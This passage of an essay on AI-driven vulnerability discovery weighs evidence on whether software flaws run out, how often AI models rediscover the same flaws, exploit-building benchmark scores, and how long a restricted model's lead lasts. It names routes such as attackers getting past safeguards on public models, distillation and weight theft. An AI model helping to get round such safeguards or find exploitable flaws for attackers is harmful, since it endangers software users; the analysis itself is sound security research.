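| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

The *p* value is the chance of seeing a slope at least this steep if the true rate of discovery were constant, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Discovery slowed in three of the four systems, but never by enough to rule out luck. FreeBSD had only 39 flaws over about three years, so the test could have missed a real decline in its stock of flaws.

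Rescorla also grouped flaws from a wider set of programs by the year each flaw first appeared. Flaws from 1999 showed a clear decline, while those from 1997, 1998 and 2000 showed no significant one. The result for 2000 fell just short of significance, and became significant when he filled in about 100 missing version numbers. He distrusted results that appeared or disappeared with small changes to the data, and thought they were probably artefacts.

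Rescorla's main difficulty was statistical censoring. His data ended in 2003, so they could include a flaw from 2000 only if somebody found it within about three years. The number of flaws found at older ages therefore falls towards zero whether or not the flaws are running out. Grouping flaws by year reduces this error but does not remove it from the last few quarters of each group, so Rescorla disregarded the apparent improvement in those quarters for the 1998 and 2000 groups.

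When he ignored the problem and pooled all 1,391 flaws, he found a decline with a half-life of about two and a half years. Censoring exaggerates the decline, so he treated this as the most favourable estimate the data could support. Severe flaws declined no faster than the rest.

Other problems with the database could have hidden a decline. ICAT listed only flaws with CVE numbers, and Ozment points out that many flaws found before the CVE list began in September 1999 never received one. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1 both came out in 1996, so the database may lack many of their early flaws. That would make the number found in later years look relatively high.

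Rescorla claimed only that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, and he asked for better data. This is a weaker claim than saying that the stock of flaws does not run down, but it still troubled people who looked for flaws for a living.

### OpenBSD's old code

In 2005, Ozment found signs in data from OpenBSD that the operating system's flaws were running out. A larger data set the next year confirmed the decline but showed that it began later and was slower than he had first estimated.

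For this second attempt, *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD's code for seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3, released in May 1998. They used the project's change records to trace each flaw's origin instead of relying on a database. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 were already in version 2.3. The old code contained most of the flaws mainly because it made up most of the system. In the last version they studied, 61% of the lines had not changed since 1998.

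People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. On the trend test that Rescorla had also used, the decline took six years to become statistically significant. He had only about three years of data for FreeBSD and Red Hat, so he might well have missed a decline of this kind. (Ozment and Schechter say that he found one in Red Hat 6.2, but his paper tests version 7.0 and reports no significant trend.)

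Ozment and Schechter tried seven mathematical models of how software becomes more reliable, and one passed their tests of fit and prediction. According to that model, people were finding an original flaw about every 20 days in 1998 and every 42 days in 2005, by which time they had found 68% of the original flaws. That implies about 40 remained after seven and a half years of work by a team known for its attention to security. People found the first half of the known original flaws within 2.6 years. The median for all the original flaws is longer, because that figure leaves out those not yet found.

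The decline may also have happened because people searched less hard, since Ozment and Schechter could not measure effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, later examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software and 21 for Apache Tomcat, a web server. They found that the number of fixes in each project rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. More flaws may draw in more people, or more people may fix more flaws, but in both cases the number of fixes partly reflects how much work people did.

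OpenBSD was also more likely than most projects to show a decline, because its developers had long put security first. Ozment and Schechter chose it for that reason, reasoning that if it showed no decline, less careful projects presumably would not either. They did find a decline, which shows that careful developers can reduce the number of flaws left in old code but is weaker evidence about other projects.

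In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. In both programs the number of known flaws per line of code fell from release to release, with a few exceptions. But censoring affects this result as it affected Rescorla's, because a recent release appears to have fewer flaws partly because people have had less time to find them, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. In 2026, for example, Mozilla fixed a flaw that had been in Firefox for 20 years. It was in every Firefox release they studied, but they could not have counted it because their data ended in 2020.

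### How long flaws survive

Measuring how old flaws are when they are fixed partly avoids the problem of varying search effort, because a year of heavier searching does not by itself change the average age much. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) matched 5,914 CVEs in eleven open-source projects with the changes that fixed them. For 1,171 they knew which earlier change had introduced the flaw, and for most of the rest they estimated the date from the history of the surrounding lines.

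The average flaw had been in the code for 1,501 days, or about four years. The average was about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL. The ages roughly followed an exponential curve, as the Goel-Okumoto model would predict. On that curve, code that nobody changes would have about 30% of its original flaws left after five years.

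That sounds like good news for the idea of a stock that runs down. But the average age of the flaws that developers fixed was rising, by about 43 days a year across all the projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues considered two opposite explanations:

- Developers are fixing flaws faster than they add them. Few new flaws remain to find, so the ones that turn up are increasingly old.
- Developers are adding flaws at least as fast as they fix them, and the flaws grow older simply because the code does.

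If young flaws were becoming scarce, the curve should have changed shape. It kept its shape while the average rose, so the researchers thought the pessimistic explanation more likely. This evidence is indirect, because they inferred the inflow of new flaws from the ages of flaws rather than counting it. The trend also varied by project, with lifetimes rising clearly in Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server but staying flat in Firefox. In Chromium, the gap between the age of the flaws and the age of the code in general was widening, which the researchers read as a possible sign of maturity.

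Both findings can be true. Each batch of code loses flaws as it ages, while programmers add new code fast enough to keep the total number of flaws from falling.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also predicted how a powerful new search tool would affect the average age of flaws. At first the average should rise, as the tool finds very old flaws. Once those are gone, it should fall well below its old level, because the tool catches new flaws soon after programmers introduce them. They looked for this pattern in Linux after modern fuzzers came into wide use around 2016 but did not find it. One explanation is that fuzzing kept improving, so it kept finding very old flaws. Another is that most of the bugs fuzzers find in Linux never get a CVE number, so they were not in the data. The same pattern would be a good test for AI models, which have found many old flaws so far.

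### Firefox's two harvests

Mozilla has published unusually detailed figures on the effect of a stronger tool on Firefox. Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in the browser in each month of 2025, for a total of 258, according to the chart that Willison transcribed. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April.

Firefox 148 fixed 22 flaws that Mozilla and Anthropic had found with Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 that Mozilla found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Because the two searches differed in almost every way, this twelvefold increase is not strong evidence against the stock running down. After the first search, Mozilla built its own search system, ran it on many machines at once and improved its instructions to the model. Mozilla reported that even Opus 4.6 found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws in this system, so the figure of 22 understates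 what the older model could do.

The breakdown of April's fixes gives a slightly fairer comparison. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 flaws and Mozilla's staff found another 111. Roughly a third of the 111 came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other AI models in the same system, and a third came from older methods such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 of the month's fixes and the other models for about 37, though the split also depends on how much Mozilla used each. The 41 outside reports alone exceeded the total from all sources in any month of 2025, so other people were evidently searching harder or better too.

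If a stronger tool enlarges the stock of findable flaws, the second round of discoveries should be larger than the first. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an old tool can find 100 of them. After it has found 95, discoveries nearly stop and the program looks almost clean. A new tool can find 600, including all 100 that the old one could find. That leaves 505 to discover, all of which were already in the program when it looked almost clean.

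Some of the flaws Mozilla described fit this pattern. One appeared only when a web page added more than 65,535 rows to a table, which overflowed a field too small to hold the number. Fuzzers had missed it for years. Another, a 15-year-old flaw in a minor page element, appeared only when several rare conditions occurred together in distant parts of the browser.

A rough calculation suggests how far the old methods fell short. If flaws enter and leave a program at the same steady rate, the number present at any moment is that rate multiplied by the average time each one survives. Alexopoulos and colleagues put the average lifetime in Firefox at 1,339 days, or 3.7 years:

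258 fixes a year × 3.7 years ≈ 950 flaws

So at any time, Firefox contained about 950 flaws that the old methods would eventually have found. This estimate could be far off, because the lifetimes come from flaws fixed by 2020 and Mozilla often put several bugs under one CVE number. In February, March and April 2026, Mozilla fixed 560 flaws. If the old methods could have found nearly every flaw, new ones should have started to become harder to find within months.

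### Firefox in October and other later counts

Flaws in Firefox had not obviously become harder to find by the autumn of 2026. Mozilla released Firefox 159 on 27 October with fixes for 167 CVEs (Security NEXT, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026), from the Brazilian news site TecStudio, attributes the discoveries to work with OpenAI's tools. If that is right, another company's models were still finding flaws in Firefox six months after Mythos Preview had searched it. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) confirms that its engineers still use leading AI models and that many recent releases included more security fixes, but it does not name the models.

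The April figure of 271 and the October figure of 167 aren't directly comparable, so the drop doesn't show that the stock of flaws is running down. The April figure covers only what Mythos Preview found, while the October figure covers every CVE in the release. Mozilla's counting has also changed, because in April it grouped 316 bugs found by its staff under three CVE numbers, and it now publishes a separate advisory for each bug. Mozilla also sped up its release cycle in September, so Firefox 159 contained work from a shorter period. Version 158 had come out only two weeks earlier, on 13 October, the date that CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Mozilla* (2026) gives for Mozilla's security bulletins on that version.

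At 167 fixes every two weeks, Mozilla would fix about 360 flaws a month, a seventh fewer than in April and about 17 times the monthly average for 2025. One release is weak evidence for a monthly rate, but the program does not seem close to running out of findable flaws.

The mix of severities had hardly changed either. Of the 271 flaws from April, Mozilla rated 66% high, 30% moderate and 4% low. In Firefox 159 the shares were 65%, 31% and 4%. If defenders had already fixed most of the serious flaws, we would expect the share of minor ones to grow. But Mozilla bases its ratings mostly on the kind of crash a flaw causes, and a flaw that causes a dangerous crash may still be very hard to exploit.

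These counts don't distinguish between three causes: old flaws that earlier searches missed, new flaws that programmers have added since April, and more or better searching. The cleanest test would be to run the same model with the same effort on code that had been changed only by repairs. Firefox's Extended Support Releases come close to this, because they receive security fixes but almost no new features. CERT-FR's notice shows that on 13 October Mozilla was still fixing flaws in the edition based on Firefox 115, which came out in 2023. So people were apparently still finding flaws in code more than three years old, six months after the large batch of finds in April. The notice lists the affected editions but not the number of flaws in each, so it can't show whether the finds were slowing.

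Curl offers another partial test. Mythos Preview found almost nothing in it in the spring, but OSS-Scanner found five more vulnerabilities in November. Unless programmers had added all five in between, the spring scan missed at least one. Still, after years of searches by many people and tools, curl's maintainers found only minor flaws in both sets of results. We might expect this if the serious flaws that current models can find had become scarce. But curl is much smaller than a browser, and a small stock of flaws is easier to run down.

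Other vendors were also fixing many flaws. In the same week as Firefox 159, Security NEXT headlines reported 52 fixes in a Chrome update, four of them for critical flaws, and almost 300 in an Apple macOS update. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the programs. Braun and Kerschbaumer point out that vendors need not assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover themselves, so a company can look safer by publishing less.

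Evidence from AI searches so far only weakly supports the claim that a given tool can find a finite number of flaws, because no tool has stayed the strongest for long enough to exhaust its stock. Fixing flaws still helps defenders, because an attacker with an equal model can no longer find the ones Mozilla fixed if the browser is up to date. But a later, better model may let attackers find a new set of flaws, so a head start with one model does not determine whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage with the next.

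### New code

Removing flaws from old code gives defenders a lasting benefit only if programmers do not replace them with new ones. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 flaws that Ozment and Schechter studied entered the code in later releases. The rate ranged from none to 33 reported flaws per million new or altered lines. The release with the highest rate had added OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys. Code that protects secrets may contain more mistakes that count as vulnerabilities, or more people may look for them there.

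Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between how much code changed in a release and how many flaws it introduced. They compared only eight releases, and the relationship was in the expected direction, so this is weak evidence that volume does not matter. Shi and colleagues had a longer record and found that flaws per line of new code fluctuated without steadily improving. OpenBSD and Firefox had fewer known flaws per line in 2020 mostly because developers had repaired the code they inherited.

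AI coding tools make the question more pressing because they let programmers produce code faster. Suppose programmers ship *k* times as much code as before, with the same number of flaws per line. To keep the inflow where it was, checks before release have to catch this share of the new flaws:

share = 1 − 1/*k*

If the amount of code doubles, the checks must catch half the new flaws to keep the number that get through from rising. If the amount of code grows fivefold, they must catch 80%, and if the AI also makes twice as many mistakes per line as the people it replaces, they must catch 90%. These are percentages of the flaws that the project's existing testing would miss.

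Mozilla's engineers expected their planned checks of each code change to work at least as well as searching whole files. A change is plausibly easier to check than an old file, since it is usually small and its author still remembers what it was for. But a flaw that a 2026 model misses joins the stock and stays there until a better model can find it, and that model may belong to an attacker.

Repairs are new code, so they can contain flaws too. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a flaw in Linux that a programmer introduced in 2015. About a year later, a code cleanup that nobody had labelled as a security fix removed it. Six months after that, a new feature brought the flaw back, and developers fixed it within a month. A project that makes hundreds of repairs in a few weeks, as Mozilla did, has many chances to reintroduce flaws like this.

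Programmers can also reduce the inflow by switching to a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors. Mythos Preview's early searches mostly found errors of this kind. In 2024 Google reported that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. Google had written more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages without rewriting most of the old code, which improved with age as people found and fixed its flaws. Google's engineers explained the result with the same exponential decay that Alexopoulos and colleagues had measured.

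Mozilla, which helped to develop Rust and uses it in Firefox, says that it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust prevents only certain classes of flaw, though very common ones. Rust does not prevent mistakes in logic, such as a login check that lets in the wrong person. Still, Android's experience suggests that a head start would do the most lasting good in old C and C++ code that programmers seldom touch, because they are unlikely to introduce new flaws there after defenders repair the old ones.

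## Whether attackers would find the same flaws

Even in old code that programmers seldom touch, a fix protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Rescorla doubted that this happened often. A reader objected on a mailing list in June 2004 that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla replied that fairly obvious and serious bugs go unreported for years, which suggests that people's discoveries are largely independent.

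Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, shows why that inference is weak. It sat in the code for years until a Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014, according to *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017). A flaw may survive because few people are looking for it, and two people may both find it once they start.

Attackers don't publish what they find, so researchers have mostly counted how often two people report the same flaw to the software's maker.

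### Duplicate reports before AI

Ozment studied Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which often name the people who reported a flaw. Of 182 flaws with a named reporter, 14 (7.7%) were found independently by two or three reporters. He confirmed that they had worked independently from their own announcements or by writing to them. The true rate was probably higher, because a second report could count only if it arrived while Microsoft was still preparing the patch, which usually took less than three months, and Microsoft may not have credited every finder.

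Ozment also suggested that people find the same flaws because they use similar tools, and because when someone publicises a new kind of mistake or a new place to search, others start looking too. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries. A new AI model that thousands of people adopt in the same month could cause a similar rush.

Herr and colleagues made a much larger count, using 2,679 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, almost all of high or critical severity. Two different parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The first version of the study, which Schneier announced in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), had used more than 4,300 flaws and put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and colleagues then discovered that Chrome's records counted some pairs of reports as duplicates even though both came from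 Google's own fuzzing system or from the same person. They checked Chrome's duplicates by hand and removed these.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied flaws that had been kept secret. It obtained 207 exploits from a private group whose members were active in the "gray and white markets" for exploits, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) defined the collision rate as the share of flaws that others independently find and disclose in a given period. CyberScoop reported that the rate was about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

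| Flaws studied | Number | Share found again | When a second find could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | 182 | 7.7% | Until the patch |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% | Until the patch |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% | Until the patch |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% | Until the patch |
| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% | Until the patch |
| Private exploits, 2002–2016 | 207 | 5.7% | Within one year |
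| Private exploits, 2002–2016 | 207 | 40% | Within 14 years |

These rates differ partly because they cover different lengths of time, as Herr and Ablon pointed out together in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). But this can't explain the whole gap. Within three months of the first report, other people had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, while RAND's figure for 90 days was under 1%.

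The kind of flaw probably matters more. People who report flaws to Google or Mozilla often want the same rewards and look at the same products, so they tend to find the same easy flaws. RAND's private group kept flaws that were useful for breaking in, mostly in closed-source software. Figures that the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues also suggest that the kind of flaw matters. Its users rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two grades. At a steady rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, 56% of the flaws in RAND's sample would have been rediscovered after 14 years. The actual figure was 40%, which suggests that the flaws still secret after the first few years were harder to find.

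The counts of duplicate reports also miss many rediscoveries. An open-source project may release a patch within a week, and after that nobody gains much by reporting the flaw again. Record-keeping is also poor. For example, OpenSSL's records credit only one of Heartbleed's two finders.

None of these studies measured the share of defenders' finds that attackers would also have made, which is the useful number for judging a head start. RAND came closest, but it started with attackers' finds, estimating that other people expose very little of a skilled attacker's private collection in a year. Herr and colleagues mention one real collection, the hacking tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers stole from the NSA and published. Somebody else had already found one of its five serious flaws, but five is far too few to give a rate. All the estimates are below 50%, the level at which disclosure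 becomes worthwhile under Rescorla's condition if secret and public attacks do equal damage, but most cover only weeks or months.

### Duplicates since AI models joined the search

The Linux kernel's security list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day by early 2026, according to the kernel developer Willy Tarreau (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most were correct, and every day two or more people reported the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools (quoted in GamingOnLinux, 2026).

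More reports would produce more duplicates even if everyone picked flaws at random. Suppose the kernel has 1,000 flaws that are equally easy to find. With ten reports a month, two would match about once every two years. With 200 a month, about 20 pairs would match every month. So the increase that Tarreau described could account for frequent duplicates even if the tools were not similar.

The timing suggests that the tools matter too. The kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, describes several researchers using AI to find the same bugs at once, "often on the same day". In the random example, fewer than one pair a month would arrive on the same day. When a new model comes out, people may immediately run it over the same files, much as they once rushed to search graphics libraries.

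PHP2Shell is the name for the PHP flaws whose disclosure went wrong in October 2026. Calif, Wiz and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem within 38 days, though Calif was working under an OpenAI programme and so wasn't entirely independent. It is disputed whether attackers had also found the flaws. Moussouris reports that Chainguard's chief executive justified shipping the fix early by saying that exploits were already in use, while the PHP Foundation said its team had found no working public exploit. The case shows how quickly several capable teams can arrive at a serious flaw, but people heard about it because the teams found the same one, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

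Anthropic's public ledger of its findings offers a larger sample. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates among the 37,966 findings listed on 2 November, or 4.4%. (A table in the same article gives 1,670.) The ledger had only two duplicates in early September. VulnCheck attributes the increase to findings waiting longer, which makes it more likely that somebody else will find and fix the flaws first. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches, so some of the increase may come from duplicates being recorded late.

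The 4.4% probably understates the overlap. Anthropic can't mark a finding as a duplicate until somebody has compared it with other reports, and maintainers had received only 5,087 of the findings by then. If all the duplicates were among those 5,087, they would make up about a third of them. It's also unclear from the total whether the other finder was a person, another company's model or another user of Claude.

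Bug bounties allow a rough comparison between AI and human searchers. Two researchers spent five months building an automated AI bug hunter, and 35 of the 126 flaws it reported (28%) were duplicates, according to PentesterLab (2026). Bugcrowd's duplicate rates for moderately severe flaws before 2018 were about the same. The two sets of figures aren't quite equivalent, since a reporter learns only of people who found the flaw earlier, but this system did not obviously duplicate others' findings more often than human bug hunters used to.

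### What different models find in the same code

In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) directly measured how much AI models overlap in the flaws they find. They ran 24 models twice each on one commercial-scale program, a gateway that passes requests to language models. The program's flaws had not yet been made public. Removing duplicates and reviewing the results left 265 security flaws, of which 38, or 14%, were each found by only one model.

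Most flaws that one model found could therefore be found by at least one other. Yet the best model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, found only 160 in its two runs. A defender who fixed everything that model reported, and used no other, would have left 105 flaws that an attacker using the other 23 models could find. Defenders need several models to remove the flaws that attackers will find, even if they have the strongest one available. The true overlap may be lower, because all the models worked inside the same search software, which chose the same 150 or so files for each.

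A single model also finds different flaws from one run to the next. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that between 35% and 83% of the flaws a model found in either of two runs appeared in both. Snyk (2026), a security company, had Claude review the same code five times. Claude reported 161 problems that were not on Snyk's own list, of which 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Some of the 161 may have been false alarms, and Claude was much more consistent about the problems on the list.

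Overlap also depends on how much each side searches. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 copies of Mythos Preview worked together on 15 open-source projects and found 266 flaws. Copies working separately, each assigned a place to look, found 21, including 12 that the first group also found. If defenders had found the 266 flaws and attackers the 21, fixing everything the defenders found would have removed 57% of the attackers' flaws. With the roles reversed, it would have removed less than 5%.

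Anthropic's researchers describe copies of one model as "low variance", meaning that they often make the same choice where people would differ. When 30 copies started writing a game together, 18 gave their first branch of the code the same name. But the 45 copies looking for flaws built their own tools and specialised, and about half of the flaws they found were outside the directories where the separate copies had been told to look. So an attacker and a defender with the same model and a similar prompt would probably start in the same places, but a long, well-organised search could lead either of them to other parts of the code.

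### Weaker models and the flaws that Mythos Preview found

During the access window, attackers have to use weaker models, so it matters how many of the defenders' discoveries those models can reproduce. In the test that Schneier cited, Aisle made the task much easier for the cheap models by first isolating the code that contained each flaw.

In a later, larger test, *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), Aisle's researchers gave ten inexpensive models four attempts to find each of 95 flaws that Aisle's own AI system had found. The best model found 65. When the models first wrote themselves a short briefing on the code, 21 of the flaws were found by every model and 11 by none. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript programs but only 31% of those in C, and nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C.

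These rates overstate how often an attacker starting from nothing would find the flaws. Simecek and colleagues told the models which files to examine, and the flaws were already public, so the models may have seen them in training. The company also chose the flaws from those it had already succeeded in finding.

Models did much worse on flaws that Mythos Preview had found. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) covers six of them. Given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none. In April, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported that three leading models and two open-source ones all missed two of the flaws Anthropic had described, unless the testers gave them very revealing hints. Both tests are small, and neither shows whether Mythos Preview succeeded because it was a better model or because its search was longer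 and better organised. They suggest that in the spring of 2026, an attacker with an ordinary model would have missed many of the flaws that Glasswing's members were finding.

A head start helps most in that situation if attackers will find the same flaws once they get an equally capable model. The study of 24 models makes this plausible, though it involved only one program and no real attackers.

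### Why high overlap makes delay more costly

High overlap makes each early repair more valuable and each unrepaired flaw more dangerous. In the worked example with slow repairs, maintainers had fixed 300 flaws by the end of the six-month lead, and defenders had found another 535 that were still open. If attackers with the same tool would eventually find one in ten of all these flaws, the repairs would keep 30 from them, and about 54 of the open flaws would be at risk until maintainers fixed them. If attackers would find nine in ten, the repairs would keep 270 from them, and about 480 of the open flaws would be at risk.

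Much of that risk can come early. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues recorded came within about a month of the first report. If a defender finds a flaw and leaves it in a queue for three months, someone else may also know about it for most of that time.

Torvalds concluded that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time. His reasoning makes sense for a bug that any subscriber to a public model could find quickly. It is less convincing for a flaw that only a restricted model can find, because keeping that flaw secret gives the maintainer time to fix it. The secrecy lasts only until attackers get a comparable model, which may happen before the flaw is patched.

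## How long the lead lasts

A restricted model gives defenders a lead only until attackers get a tool about as good. That can happen in several ways:

- A rival company releases a comparable model, with safeguards that attackers may or may not get past.
- A developer publishes the weights of a comparable model.
- Someone steals the restricted model, or trains another model on its answers (distillation).
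- Attackers get round the safeguards on a public version of the restricted model.
- Attackers get more out of weaker models by giving them more computing time or better software to work with.

Defenders permanently lose their lead once a model's weights are published or stolen. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse "irreversible". If the developer instead keeps the weights and offers access over the internet with good safeguards, the release helps only attackers skilled enough to get past those safeguards.

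Distillation seems to copy hacking skill poorly. In July the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its model Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Kimi K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on hacking tests. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's safeguards may explain the difference, because they block advanced hacking questions, leaving Moonshot few answers to copy.

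Stopping attackers from making better use of weaker models is harder. IAPS cites AISI tests in which giving models ten times as many tokens improved their results by up to 59%. The software around a model also affects results. Semgrep tested how well several systems found flaws that let one user open another user's records. Its own purpose-built system scored 53% to 61% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep sells such systems, but the result suggests that attackers can partly make up for a weaker model by building better software around it.

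### Scores for building exploits

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the gap between Mythos Preview and its rivals with a benchmark called ExploitBench. It consists of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can reach up to 16 goals per flaw, from making the program crash to running an attacker's own code, and its score is the percentage of all available goals it reaches. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these scores, along with results on a set of difficult hacking puzzles:

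| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |

CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the three American models to see what they could do at their best. Someone using the public version of GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 would have got less help.

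Mythos Preview led its nearest rival at general hacking by a few weeks at most, but its lead at building exploits lasted longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month and was about as good at general hacking. It did slightly better on the puzzles, though within the margin of error, and scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks to Mythos Preview's 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But it was well behind at building exploits. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that on another academic benchmark of 898 real flaws, GPT-5.5 produced working exploits for 120 and Mythos Preview for 157.

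### Recognising a flaw and finding one

ExploitBench starts from a known flaw, so it can't show how long the lead in finding unknown flaws lasted. Sceptics think that lead hardly existed. Their main evidence is Aisle's test of cheap public models, but Aisle showed those models only the relevant code, and searching a whole program is much harder.

A test that uses only flawed code can't distinguish a model that raises few false alarms from one that raises many. Suppose a program has 20,000 functions (small units of code), 20 of which contain a flaw. A model that looks at one function at a time recognises 80% of the real flaws and wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of the sound functions. It finds 16 flaws whether it is shown only the 20 flawed functions or the whole program, but on the whole program it also raises 999 false alarms, so only about one report in 63 is real. If it wrongly reported only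 0.1% of the sound functions, it would raise about 20 false alarms and nearly half of its reports would be real.

Some flaws, like the 15-year-old one in Firefox, also depend on several distant parts of a program. A tester who gathers the right parts for the model has already done much of the work of finding the flaw.

False alarms are a problem even when the model runs the code. In the paper that introduced CyberGym, another benchmark, AI agents caused 759 crashes, of which people confirmed only nine as previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A model that raises many false alarms may still be good enough for an attacker, who needs just one usable flaw and can let a machine rerun the crashes. It is much less useful to a maintainer who has to deal with every report.

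Schneier pointed out that cheap models that can find a flaw but not exploit it help defenders more than attackers. Anthropic conceded in May that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting them. By June Aisle said its system was beating Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Aisle sells that system, but the claim is plausible because a good system can narrow down the code a cheap model has to search.

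### The forecasts

Forecasters disagreed partly because they were predicting different events. Alex Stamos, of the security firm Corridor, told Platformer in April that open-weight models would catch up in about six months. In early June, Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

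Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, and that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse. It did not explain how it arrived at that time frame.

Only AISI published a detailed method for its estimate. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, ranging in difficulty from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert. It then looked for an older closed model with a similar score and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

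The dates below, except those from IAPS and Anthropic, add each estimated lag to 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The IAPS and Anthropic dates come from their own forecasts.

| Source | Estimate | Basis | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos, in Platformer | About 6 months | Expert judgement | October 2026 |
| IAPS | 7 months | General lag of Chinese models | November 2026 or sooner |
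| Anthropic | 6 to 12 months, for many companies | Not given | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Strait, in Figueiredo | 5 to 7 months | Official's statement | September to November 2026 |
| AISI | 4 to 7 months | Tests of two open-weight models | August to November 2026 |

AISI warned against using its figure this way. Its tests compared open models with closed ones released up to February, so they could not show whether open models would repeat the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

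### Comparable models reach the public

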